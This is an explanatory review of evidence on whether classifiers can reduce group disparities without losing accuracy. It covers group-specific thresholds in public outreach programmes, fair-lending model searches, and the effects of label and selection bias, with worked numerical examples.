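A disparity of 50% means recall is 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other. The figure for El Salvador is uncertain. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), a follow-up on the same four problems, gives starting disparities that are all between 30% and 100%.

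The first three programmes came from projects with government agencies, and the number of places reflects what each agency could afford. The crowdfunding programme is hypothetical. It uses public data from DonorsChoose, a charity that lets teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects, and the researchers added it so that others could check their work. In every case they tested the method on past records, and no agency used the adjusted lists to hand out places.

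The models were good enough to be useful. Precision was about twice the base rate in three of the programmes and more than four times the base rate in Kansas.

### Setting thresholds on one cohort and testing them on a later one

A programme can equalise recall by giving each group its own threshold, but it has to set the thresholds before it knows the outcomes. Rodolfa and colleagues reproduced this situation with three cohorts from different dates:

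1. They trained models on the oldest cohort.
2. They used the models to rank the people in the middle cohort, whose outcomes were known by then. Within each group, they calculated the recall that the programme would reach by going down the list as far as each person.
3. They merged the groups' lists in order of that recall and took the first k people. This showed how many of the k places each group needed.
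4. They retrained the models on the middle cohort and ranked the people in the newest one. They then filled each group's places from the top of its own list.
5. They checked precision and recall against what happened to the newest cohort.

Carrying forward a number of places instead of a cutoff score keeps the programme within budget even if scores drift. The newest cohort was not used to choose the model or the thresholds, so the winner's curse can't inflate the result.

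In a hypothetical example close to the scale of the Kansas programme, 1,000 people will return to jail, 600 of them white and 400 non-white. Without the adjustment, the list of 500 contains 340 white people, of whom 180 will return, and 160 non-white people, of whom 80 will return. Recall is 30% for white people and 20% for non-white people, and overall precision is 52%. The county then moves 60 places from the white group to the non-white group. If 40% of the people removed and 40% of those added would return, the list loses 24 white people who would return and gains 24 non-white people who would. Recall becomes 26% in both groups, and precision stays at 52%.

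### What happened to precision

The first experiment used a single test cohort in Kansas and more than 60 versions of the model. Before adjustment, every version had a substantial recall disparity, so the county couldn't have solved the problem by picking a different one. After adjustment, precision changed by −0.0006 on average, or about 0.3 fewer correct selections on a list of 500. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.0087, so many versions must have gained precision while others lost it. The small average change is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the model, but weaker evidence that it would hold for another cohort, because every version ranked the same people.

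The main comparison covered ten cohorts for mental health in Kansas, nine for housing in San Jose, five for school dropout in El Salvador and ten for crowdfunding. The thresholds greatly reduced the disparities, and average precision never changed by more than one percentage point. Tests for a difference in precision gave p-values of 0.84 for mental health, 0.47 for housing, 0.71 for dropout and 0.83 for crowdfunding.

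It made no practical difference whether the researchers adjusted every model before picking one or picked the most precise model and then adjusted it. This fits Cruz and Hardt's finding on census data that a developer can look for the best scores first and reduce disparity afterwards.

In Kansas, the researchers also varied the number of places. Precision was almost identical with and without the adjustment at every number they tried. They then split the non-white group and found that, without the adjustment, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The adjustment brought the ratio close to one. The results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, were similar on average but varied more between cohorts.

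The composite model, a more elaborate strategy, uses whichever model had the highest precision for each group, then divides the places so that recall should be equal. It gained no precision, although choosing a model for each group could in principle improve the ranking within every group. It was also less effective than the simpler strategy at equalising recall, especially for Hispanic people and when places were few.

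Rodolfa and colleagues suspect overfitting. When a model is chosen because it scored best on a small group, its score tends to overstate its true performance, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose the county needs to find 30 Hispanic people who will return to jail, and the chosen model appears to have 60% precision for that group, so the county reserves 50 places. If the model's true precision is 45%, those places will reach only 22 or 23 of the 30, and recall will be a quarter lower than planned. A single model chosen on everyone's results is less prone to this error. To check the explanation, the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up from 5% to 38% of the population. The composite model matched the single model once the Hispanic share passed about 20%.

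### How large a loss the tests could have missed

The largest loss consistent with these p-values depends on the number of cohorts, the number of places and the kind of test. Rodolfa and colleagues don't say whether their t-tests compared the adjusted and ordinary lists cohort by cohort or treated them as two separate sets of results.

In Kansas, precision is about 50%, so with 500 places the standard error of one cohort's precision is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two separate averages of ten cohorts has a standard error of 2.2 × √(2/10), or 1.0 point. With so few cohorts, a true loss has to be about three times the standard error for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test might well miss a three-point loss of precision in the county, which is 15 people out of every 500.

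A comparison within each cohort is more sensitive, because most people are on both lists and only the places that go to different people add noise. The table gives the smallest loss, in percentage points, that each kind of test would have an 80% chance of detecting. The cohort-by-cohort column assumes that 12% of places go to different people, as in the example, and that 40% of those people on each list are true positives. The last column allows for real changes in precision over time, with a standard deviation of three points.

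| Programme | Cohort by cohort | Separate averages | Separate averages, with changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Housing | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Dropout | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Crowdfunding | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

Even the first column is optimistic. Removing a 250% disparity in El Salvador would probably reassign far more than 12% of the places, and if half of them were reassigned, the smallest detectable loss would double to 0.8 points. The Kansas cohorts also overlap, because a new one was added every four months but each outcome took a year to observe, so ten cohorts provide less information than ten independent samples.

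The p-values alone therefore can't rule out losses of several points. The estimates are more persuasive, because all four are below one point and come from very different programmes. A loss of that size could still matter to an agency. If precision fell by one point across El Salvador's 10,000 places, the programme would reach 100 fewer students a year who were going to drop out.

### Why a fixed number of places can keep the loss small

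Rodolfa and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the losses were so small. The first is that when places are few, the threshold is high, and people just below it are almost as likely to need help as people just above it. Moving a place from one to the other then loses little accuracy, and a few such moves are enough to reduce the disparity. The second is that the models predicted about equally well for the groups being compared. If a model were much worse at finding people who need help in one group, the programme would have to give that group many more places to find the same share of them.

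In the invented Kansas list, the effect of moving places depends heavily on who gains them. In each case below, the county moves just enough places to equalise recall.

| Share who would return among those losing and gaining places | Places moved | Recall in both groups | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40% | 60 | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| 42%, 38% | 61 | 25.8% | 51.5% |
| 42%, 10% | 105 | 22.6% | 45.3% |

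The middle row is the most realistic if the scores are accurate, because the people who lose places come from just above the old threshold and those who gain them come from just below it. The loss in that row is half a point, too small for even the most sensitive Kansas test to detect reliably. So the field results are compatible with the theory that some loss is unavoidable with a well-made model. They suggest that the loss is small but can't show that it is zero.

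The last row contradicts the second conjecture. The model cannot identify any more non-white people as high-risk, so the county has to move 105 places and reaches 34 fewer people who will return to jail.

### When scarce places make fairness expensive

In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tested the scarcity conjecture on six benchmark datasets. They equalised either recall or selection rates at every capacity from 1% to 100% of the population and measured the loss of precision. On four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, the loss was highest when places were scarce, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. The loss was highest at medium capacity on a Dutch census dataset and at high capacity on the law school data.

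This is partly because losing one true positive from a list of k people lowers precision by 1/k, so the same mistake has a larger effect on a short list. But if a programme selects 3% of people, replacing the entire list can lower accuracy by at most six points, even if precision falls from 100% to zero. An evaluation that reported only accuracy could therefore make a serious loss look small.

Goethals and colleagues agree that the loss of utility can be negligible when places are very scarce, but only if the base rate is much higher than the share selected and the model is good enough. The dropout programme easily meets the first condition. It has 10,000 places for about 300,000 students, a quarter of whom will leave, so there are more than seven future dropouts for every place. The loss stays small when many people have almost the same need, which a scarcity of places doesn't guarantee.

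The average losses are still reassuring for programmes where recall matters. Across all capacities, equalising recall reduced precision by an average of 1.4 points on COMPAS and less than a point on each of the other datasets. Equalising selection rates reduced it by an average of up to 6.9 points. At particular capacities, the losses were larger than these averages.

The same experiments support the second conjecture. Goethals and colleagues added noise to the disadvantaged group's features in the Adult dataset. The model then predicted less well for that group, and the loss from enforcing fairness grew, more steeply for equal recall than for equal selection rates. Adding noise to everyone's features reduced the loss because it also shrank the difference between the groups.

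Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that the loss from unequal prediction has, in theory, no upper limit. Suppose a programme has 100 places and serves two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 people in need. In the first group, the model can pick out 100 people of whom 80 are in need. In the second, it can't tell who is in need, so any 100 people it picks will include about ten in need.

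| Rule for dividing the places | Places, first and second group | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100, 0 | 80 |
| Equal selection rates | 50, 50 | 45 |
| Equal recall | 11, 89 | 18 |

Equal recall gives most of the places to the group for which the model's predictions are least informative, and most of those places go to people who don't need them. This waste increases as need becomes rarer. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose measuring the number of people in need reached in each group as a share of the number who would be reached if that group received every place, which here is 80 for the first group and ten for the second. Equalising these shares divides the places evenly and reaches 45 people in need. With two groups, their rule always reaches at least half as many people in need as a programme with no fairness requirement would.

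That rule limits the harm from a poor model but does not improve the model. An agency in this position might do more good by collecting better data on the second group.

There are signs of this problem further down the list in Kansas. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, compared the model's recall and false positive rates for each racial group at every possible cut-off. The groups' curves were similar near the top of the list, but the model predicted less well for Black people in the middle and lower ranges. If the county expanded its outreach far down the list, places would be less scarce and prediction would be less equal across groups. This would weaken both conditions that may have kept the fairness–accuracy trade-off small.

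The small loss of accuracy also depends on being able to move places between groups. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) simulated a programme that can serve at most 25% of people and must use one threshold for everyone. On COMPAS, putting more weight on equal recall narrowed the recall gap from 19.5 to 16.4 points, but overall recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. Under their rule, that extra weight can only raise the threshold and leave places empty, which is levelling down. Of the four public programmes, only the one in Kansas would set thresholds by race, and Rodolfa and colleagues leave the legal questions to later work.

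### Choosing a fairer model instead of moving thresholds

An agency that can't use separate thresholds might try another method for reducing disparity. Lamba and colleagues compared several such methods on the same four problems, keeping the number of places fixed.

| Method | Effect on disparity and precision |
|---|---|
| Remove the group attribute from the data | Disparity fell somewhat for crowdfunding and dropout, with some loss of precision for dropout. It rose slightly for mental health and didn't change for housing. |
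| Resample the training data | Many versions helped with crowdfunding and dropout. None produced equal recall for mental health or housing. |
| Limit the gap in false negative rates during training | Disparity fell slightly in three programmes and rose for dropout. |
| Choose among trained models | Disparity disappeared for crowdfunding, but nearly half the precision went with it. For mental health, recall was still 1.27 times as high in one group after a large loss of precision. For housing, nothing changed. |
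| Set group-specific thresholds | Disparity disappeared in most cases, with a negligible loss of precision. |
| Build a composite model | Disparity fell in all four programmes, with similar precision. |

The training method probably failed because it equalises error rates at the model's default cut-off, while the agency selects only the top few hundred people, at a much higher cut-off where equal error rates are no longer guaranteed.

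Choosing among models did badly for a different reason. Lamba and colleagues tried 16 selection rules. Some picked the most precise model within a limit on disparity, and the others picked the least disparate model within a limit on lost precision. Both approaches gave similar results. In the crowdfunding case, the models' precision was about twice the base rate, so losing nearly half of it would leave the programme almost as imprecise as a lottery. A lottery has equal recall across groups on average, so a search that puts enough weight on disparity can select a model whose recall is similar across groups because its predictions are close to random.

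This result is less encouraging than those of the retraining experiments, but the searches differed. The retraining experiments mostly compared similar models with similar accuracy, while Lamba and colleagues searched a wide range of model types and settings. They note that another set of models might have offered a better choice. Their results show that an agency can't count on finding a fair model among the ones it happens to have trained.

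The composite models succeeded because they used a separate threshold for each group. When the researchers combined the best model for each group but used a single threshold, neither disparity nor precision improved on the original model. For housing, by far the smallest dataset with 4,593 properties, training a separate model on each group's data alone reduced precision considerably and reversed the direction of the disparity.

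### Field evidence since 2021

Johnson County later ran a randomised trial of its outreach, and the 2025 report by Rodolfa and colleagues confirms that the model can predict future returns to jail. In the highest-risk tier, 51% of the control group returned within a year. The trial enrolled people from high, medium and low risk tiers to find out who benefits most. It didn't test the recall-equalising thresholds, which the researchers still planned to add before regular use.

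The trial also bears on whether precision is the right measure of utility. Among the highest-risk people, outreach raised the share using the county's mental health services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16%. The estimated fall in jail bookings was 3.7 points, with a p-value of 0.41, so it is unclear whether outreach kept anyone out of jail. Precision is the share of people on the list who would return to jail, whether or not a visit would help them. Moving places from one group to another leaves the programme's benefit unchanged only if outreach works equally well for the people who gain places and those who lose them.

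A limited search found no field study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats or contradicts the threshold result. The nearest recent evidence is *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), which used 26 million US home sales to study the valuations on which counties base property tax bills. These valuations tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. In simulations, adding more information about each property usually made valuations more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. The setting differs from programmes with limited places because valuations are amounts of money, not yes-or-no decisions, and nobody competes for a place. The gains came from improving crude models, as did the clearest joint gains in the retraining experiments.

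## Evidence from lending

Lending is a hard test of the idea that disparity can be reduced without losing utility. A lender measures utility in money, and a default usually costs it far more than a good loan earns. US law also restricts the use of race, sex and close proxies for them in credit decisions, so a lender may not be allowed to set the group-specific thresholds that worked well for the public programmes. The earlier searches on mortgage and consumer-finance data mostly counted wrong decisions without estimating their financial cost.

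### What one threshold change does to approvals and profit

Suppose a lender earns $100 from each borrower who repays and loses $400 on each one who defaults. If an applicant will repay with probability p, the expected profit from approving them is:

$$100p - 400(1-p)$$

This is positive only when p is above 80%. That is the earlier threshold of λ/(1 + λ), with λ = 4 because a default costs four times what a good loan earns.

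The lender has 1,000 applicants from a lower-income area, and its scores are correct probabilities of repayment. It approves the 700 who score above 80%. Lowering the threshold to 70% would approve another 100 people, of whom 75 would repay.

| | Threshold of 80% | Threshold of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 665 | 740 |
| Approved, would default | 35 | 60 |
| Refused, would repay | 175 | 100 |
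| Refused, would default | 125 | 100 |
| Recall | 79% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 84% |
| Profit | $52,500 | $50,000 |

If recall in the lender's other neighbourhoods is 88%, the lower threshold closes a nine-point gap in recall. It also raises accuracy by five points, so anyone who measured utility by accuracy would find no trade-off, even though the lender's profit falls by almost 5%.

The loss depends heavily on λ. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a typical prime credit card lender may need as many as six good accounts to make up for one default, while a subprime lender may need about three. The same 100 approvals would lose $7,500 at six to one and break even at three to one.

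### Separate thresholds for lower-income neighbourhoods

Meursault and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia tested separate thresholds on credit-bureau records from 2000 to 2021, using a sample of about one in 2,000 Americans with a credit file. They grouped people by neighbourhood, counting a census tract as low- or moderate-income if its median income was below 80% of the metropolitan area's median. Among people who weren't already in default, defined as being at least 90 days behind on any account, 14.0% of those in lower-income tracts defaulted within two years, compared with 7.8% elsewhere.

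They predicted repayment with logistic regression and with XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting. They trained each model on two years of data, left the two-year gap needed to observe the outcomes, and tested it on the following two years. They repeated this eight times, so the tests run from 2004 to 2019 and include the financial crisis.

The simulated lender first chose the single threshold that maximised profit, with λ set at 4. In the most recent training data, XGBoost approved 91% of people who would repay in higher-income tracts but only 85% in lower-income ones. To close the gap, the lender lowered the threshold for lower-income tracts only. Nobody in a higher-income tract lost a loan, so this was levelling up. Closing the gap by moving both thresholds would have been slightly more profitable.

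The table gives results on the later test data. The researchers scaled profit so that the best result equals 1,000.

| Model and rule | Recall gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one threshold | About 7 points | Just under 990 |
| XGBoost, one threshold | About 6 points | 1,000 |
| XGBoost, separate thresholds | About 0 | About 994 |

Closing the gap therefore lowered profit by about 0.6%. A lender that moved from logistic regression to XGBoost and adopted separate thresholds at the same time would end up with no gap and higher profit than it started with. Meursault and colleagues' journal version (2025) makes this link between better prediction and affordable fairness its opening argument. (The figures here are from the 2022 working paper.)

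Compared with its old model, the lender gains on both measures. But it earns 0.6% less profit than it would if it adopted XGBoost and kept one threshold. As in the retraining experiments, a lender that already has a good model can't gain on both measures this way.

Separate thresholds also lead the lender to approve more people who would default. For every 100 people in lower-income tracts, the number of approved borrowers who would repay rose from 58.6 to 68.2, and the number who would default rose from 2.3 to 4.1. About 16% of the newly approved people would default, compared with 4% of those approved before. Meursault and colleagues consider these defaulters harmed by the policy, because a default damages their finances and access to credit.

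These counts don't fit the reported loss of profit. With λ at 4, an extra 9.6 good loans and 1.8 defaults would raise profit by 2.4 units per 100 residents. Profit would fall only if a default lost more than about 5.3 good loans earn. The increase in good loans is also nearly twice what closing a six-point gap should require. Either the two sets of figures come from different data or settings, or one of them is wrong. A loss is plausible, because moving away from the most profitable threshold should reduce profit, but 0.6% is a rough estimate.

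The profit measure is also rough, because it treats all loans as the same size and ignores interest rates, which a real lender could raise for riskier borrowers. The researchers assume that people would repay a new loan as reliably as they repaid their existing debts. That gives them repayment outcomes for people the simulated lender refuses, which a real lender doesn't have.

It is unclear whether a US lender could legally use these thresholds, because where people live is often a proxy for race. Meursault and colleagues suggested trying them in special purpose credit programmes, which federal law allows lenders to set up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, has since added prohibitions and conditions for such programmes when a for-profit company runs them, in its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*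 (2026). NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that it practically eliminates the option for those companies. The CFPB also withdrew its earlier guidance on setting up the programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

### When accurate pricing requires race and gender

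Most lenders also decide what interest rate to charge, so a model can treat groups differently even among the people it approves. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online lending platform made in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or gender. It gave the researchers all the information its model used about each borrower, which outside auditors rarely get.

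Researchers have compared how profitable loans were for each group. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much for the risk they posed. Comparing default rates would be less informative, because groups can have different default rates even when the lender judges every applicant correctly.

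| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this does not explain the differences. It could have if Black borrowers and men had been low-risk groups, but they were among the groups with the highest target returns and the largest losses.

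Coots and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to miscalibration, a mismatch between predicted risks and actual default rates. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same information. They conclude that the platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers.

An invented example shows how a model that ignores gender can do this. Suppose a man and a woman have identical files, and the model predicts a 10% chance of default for each. But among people with such files, 12% of men and 8% of women default. The lender wants an 8% return on a one-year loan and recovers nothing after a default.

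| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate if the model ignores gender | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Lender's actual expected return | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Interest rate if the model uses gender | 17.4% | 22.7% |
| Lender's expected return with that rate | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The model's predictions for the two of them are correct on average but wrong for each individually. Including gender corrects the error. Coots and colleagues found that including race and gender would also correct the miscalibration in the real data, but they note that doing so would violate fair lending law.

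Fairness in lending can mean ignoring race and gender or charging borrowers according to their actual risk. The platform's model ignored race and gender, and as a result it did not charge borrowers according to their risk. If the law allowed the model to use race and gender, it would be more accurate and the groups' returns would be closer together, so risk-based fairness would improve along with accuracy.

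That correction wouldn't necessarily help disadvantaged groups. Women would pay less, but Black borrowers, whose risk the model had been underestimating, would pay more. Someone who cares most about equal access to affordable credit might prefer the miscalibrated model.

The returns come only from people who received loans, so they can't show whether the platform wrongly refused anyone. The loans also ran through the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' repayments more than others'. The platform had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names, which makes the comparisons less precise. The results are good evidence that a model can misprice risk by group without using group membership, but weaker evidence about the size or direction of the errors at other lenders.

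### How lenders search for alternatives

Lenders rarely publish the results of their searches for less discriminatory models. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, including vendors, from dozens of organisations. Some of the researchers had also written *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which argues that firms should have to search for such models. The sample includes no one from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and people who do this work may describe it favourably.

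Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams review a model's features for proxies and test the riskiest models for disparate impact. If they find a disparity, many look for a less discriminatory model.

Most participants relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one feature, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity has shrunk. With 100 features, this produces only 100 alternatives. It also tends to fail when features overlap. If a lender drops savings balance, the new model can often recover much of the same information from income and card balances. One engineer said the method no longer works.

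A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of models with different features and settings. From those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original model, they choose the one with the smallest group disparity. Some lawyers accept this method because the lender uses demographic data only to compare finished models.

Many lenders keep that data away from the people who build the models, to avoid any suggestion that race influenced the design. One engineer said developers were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the test results that showed what was wrong with it. Another lender lets developers run an automatic bias check but limits how often they can use it, so that they can't work out people's race from the results. The lender adopted this limit for legal reasons, but it should also reduce the winner's curse.

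The interviews don't show how often these searches succeed or how much they reduce disparities, but they suggest that a lender using only drop-one analysis has learned little about whether a better model exists.

### How much performance lenders will give up

Lenders varied widely in how much performance they would give up to reduce group disparity, and many participants said almost none. Some lenders rejected any model that performed even slightly worse than the original. The business side usually made the final decision, and it could keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

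One outside specialist described modellers who had a model with a KS statistic of 0.50 and refused to consider an alternative with 0.49. The KS statistic is the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate at any threshold. Even a difference this small can matter. If the alternative had a false positive rate one percentage point higher at the lender's threshold, the lender in the first example would approve 1.6 more defaulters per 1,000 applicants and lose $640, or 1.2% of its profit.

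Other objections are hard to defend. Another specialist had heard modellers call a change of 0.000001 in AUROC meaningful. Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 default, and each model has an AUROC of about 0.75. Even if the errors in the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.0013, which is more than a thousand times the loss of 0.000001.

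Participants also pointed out a double standard. Some lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A lender could reply that it values the lost performance but tolerates the decline because retraining is expensive. Still, tolerating the decline shows that the lender can operate with a loss of that size.

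The online lending platform Upstart had a similar public dispute with its fair lending monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax. Upstart had agreed to the monitoring in 2020 with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. When the monitorship ended in 2024, Upstart and the firm were at an impasse over whether a less discriminatory model was an acceptable replacement if its measured accuracy was somewhat lower. They disagreed, in effect, about the equivalence margin, so more test data couldn't have settled the dispute.

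### Claims of free gains

Companies such as Zest AI and FairPlay sell software that searches for less discriminatory models, and they say it helps lenders approve more people with little or no extra risk. They may be right about some lenders, especially those with outdated models. But they have a financial interest in the claim, and outsiders can rarely check it against loan-level data.

Advocates can also overstate the gains. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, cites an estimate that financial institutions would earn $2 billion more in annual revenue if Black customers had the same access to financial products as white customers. That estimate doesn't subtract losses from defaults.

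Richard Pace, a fair-lending consultant, disputes claims that lending models can be made fairer with little loss of performance. In a series of articles called *Fool's Gold*, he argues that these claims rely too much on overall accuracy measures, which can hide the higher risk of the people the new model approves. AUROC, for example, covers every applicant, including many whom either model would clearly approve or refuse. It can therefore fall only slightly even when defaults rise sharply near the threshold, where the decisions change.

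The Philadelphia figures support part of this argument, since newly approved borrowers were about four times as likely to default as existing ones. But riskier loans can still be profitable. With λ at 4, a lender makes money on any group of borrowers with a default rate below 20%, so loans with a 16% default rate would be profitable. With λ at 6, the limit is about 14%, and the same loans would lose money. A lender or vendor that claims a free gain should therefore report the default rate and profit for the applicants whose decisions changed, as well as the whole model's accuracy.

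Lenders' behaviour is weak evidence against large gains in fairness without lost profit. Several interviewees said that their firms searched for fairer models only because of regulation. If a search reliably found fairer models that were just as profitable, lenders would lose little by adopting them and might gain customers, so they would have a reason to search voluntarily. But many have searched only with crude methods, and one lawyer said that testing without a legal requirement could create legal risk.

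### The current legal position

The CFPB says in its rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against credit discrimination, doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and lawsuits in Washington, DC, and Massachusetts are challenging it. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, although the federal housing department has proposed removing its regulation on them and leaving the standard to the courts (HUD, 2026). Many state laws also allow them, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

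The change could lead lenders to search less even where they can still be sued. Participants in the interview study said regulators' inspections influenced their work more than the threat of private lawsuits did. One lawyer said the firm documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant inspection. The interviews took place before the rule changed, so they don't show whether lenders have continued to search.

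## When the recorded outcomes are biased or incomplete

A lender can count defaults, so its records of who repaid are fairly trustworthy. Other organisations train classifiers on managers' ratings or arrests, which can be wrong more often for one group than for another. This problem is called label bias, and the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had a version of it. When a model is tested against biased records, repeating their errors raises its measured accuracy.

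### A fairer model that looks less accurate

Suppose a firm has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group are qualified. Managers rated everyone in A correctly. In B, they rated 20 of the 50 qualified applicants as unqualified because of employment gaps, which nobody in A has. The firm trains model 1 on these ratings, so the model learns to reject most people with employment gaps. Model 2 ignores the gaps.

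| Applicants in group B | Number | Model 1 selects | Model 2 selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and rated qualified | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Qualified but rated unqualified | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Unqualified | 50 | 5 | 5 |

In group A, both models select 45 of the 50 qualified applicants and five of the 50 unqualified ones.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, A and B | 50%, 36% | 50%, 50% |
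| Accuracy against the ratings | 89% | 82% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 83% | 90% |
| Recall against the ratings, A and B | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| Recall against the truth, A and B | 90%, 62% | 90%, 90% |

Closing the selection gap lowers accuracy by seven points when measured against the ratings, but raises it by seven points when measured against who is actually qualified. The ratings also hide model 1's recall gap, because they label many of the qualified people it rejects as unqualified.

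Defrance and colleagues found a similar reversal in a dataset of 856 school students that records both their actual results and other people's predictions of them. They trained models on the predictions, which they assumed were more biased than the actual results. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions but more accurate when measured against the actual results. Methods that looked better on the predictions also tended to do worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results may also be biased, but few datasets allow this comparison.

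### Simulations with known outcomes

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated people whose true outcomes were known and didn't depend on their group, then changed some of the recorded outcomes to one group's disadvantage. They trained an ordinary classifier and three fairness methods on the biased records and scored each by F1, which combines precision and recall.

The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than the ordinary one when tested against the biased records, but they scored higher against the true outcomes, and their lead grew as the researchers added more bias. Although the simulation made the true outcomes fair, Wick and colleagues argue that this didn't guarantee that fairer classifiers would be more accurate, since a classifier that decides at random is also fair.

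They repeated the test on COMPAS, treating the recorded reoffending as true and adding label bias to it. When they resampled the data so that both groups had the same base rate, fairness again raised true accuracy. When they left the base rates unequal, the fairness methods lowered true accuracy when the added bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large. So the gain depends on the groups' true base rates being closer than the biased labels make them appear.

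Another experiment added selection bias by leaving people out of the training data, mostly members of one group who had good outcomes. The two methods that enforced fairness on the training data overcorrected and treated the other group unfairly.

An example in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) helps to explain why. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of B's qualified members are missing from the training data. For every 100 people in B, the data contain 25 who are qualified and 50 who aren't. A perfect classifier would select 50% of A in these data but only 33% of B. To equalise the rates by selecting more of B, a developer has to accept a quarter of B's unqualified people. In the full population, the resulting classifier selects 62.5% of B and 50% of A.

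In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. Label bias changes the recorded outcomes but not the people in the data, so a classifier's selection gap is the same in the data as in the population. Selection bias changes who is in the data, so even the correct classifier can show a gap in the data, and a developer who forces that gap to zero moves away from the correct classifier.

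The third fairness method in the simulations avoided the overcorrection. It measured the selection gap on a separate set of people who had no recorded outcomes but were representative of the population. A published NeurIPS review of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) calls this reliance on fair unlabelled data a critical limitation. A lender with records of all its applicants might have such data, but an employer whose advertisements never reached some qualified people would not.

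### When equal recall recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl ask when a developer with only distorted data can still find the classifier that would be best on undistorted data. They assume unlimited data and a population in which the best classifier selects the same share of each group. That classifier also misclassifies the same share of each group, η, with errors occurring at random. The data for group A are correct. In group B, each truly positive person stays in the data with probability β₊ and each truly negative person with probability β₋. Each truly positive person who remains is then recorded as negative with probability ν.

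The developer picks the most accurate classifier on these data among those with equal recall on the same data. If r is B's share of the population, this is the truly best classifier when:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_-\right] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_- - \eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\right] > 0$$

The first condition means that recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among all the people the best classifier would select. The second means the reverse among the people it would reject.

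Suppose the best classifier would select 300 people in A and 100 in B, and 80% of each are truly positive. The data include everyone, but 70% of B's positives are recorded as negative. Of the 100 people the classifier would select in B, only 24 appear positive. A developer who looks only at recorded accuracy will reject all 100, which cuts the recorded mistakes among them from 76 to 24.

Requiring equal recall discourages the developer from rejecting the 100 people in B. Doing so would reduce recall in B to zero or close to it, so the developer would have to reject the 300 people in A as well. Because A's records are correct, rejecting all 400 would raise the recorded mistakes among them from 136 to 264. The developer therefore accepts them all, which is the right decision.

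They can do so only if A is large enough. With 100 people in A and 300 in B, keeping everyone would produce 248 recorded mistakes, while rejecting everyone would produce only 152. Under the equal-recall rule, the developer would then reject everyone, an extreme case of levelling down. Blum and Stangl show that if B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the recovery works for any β₊ and β₋ above zero and any ν below one.

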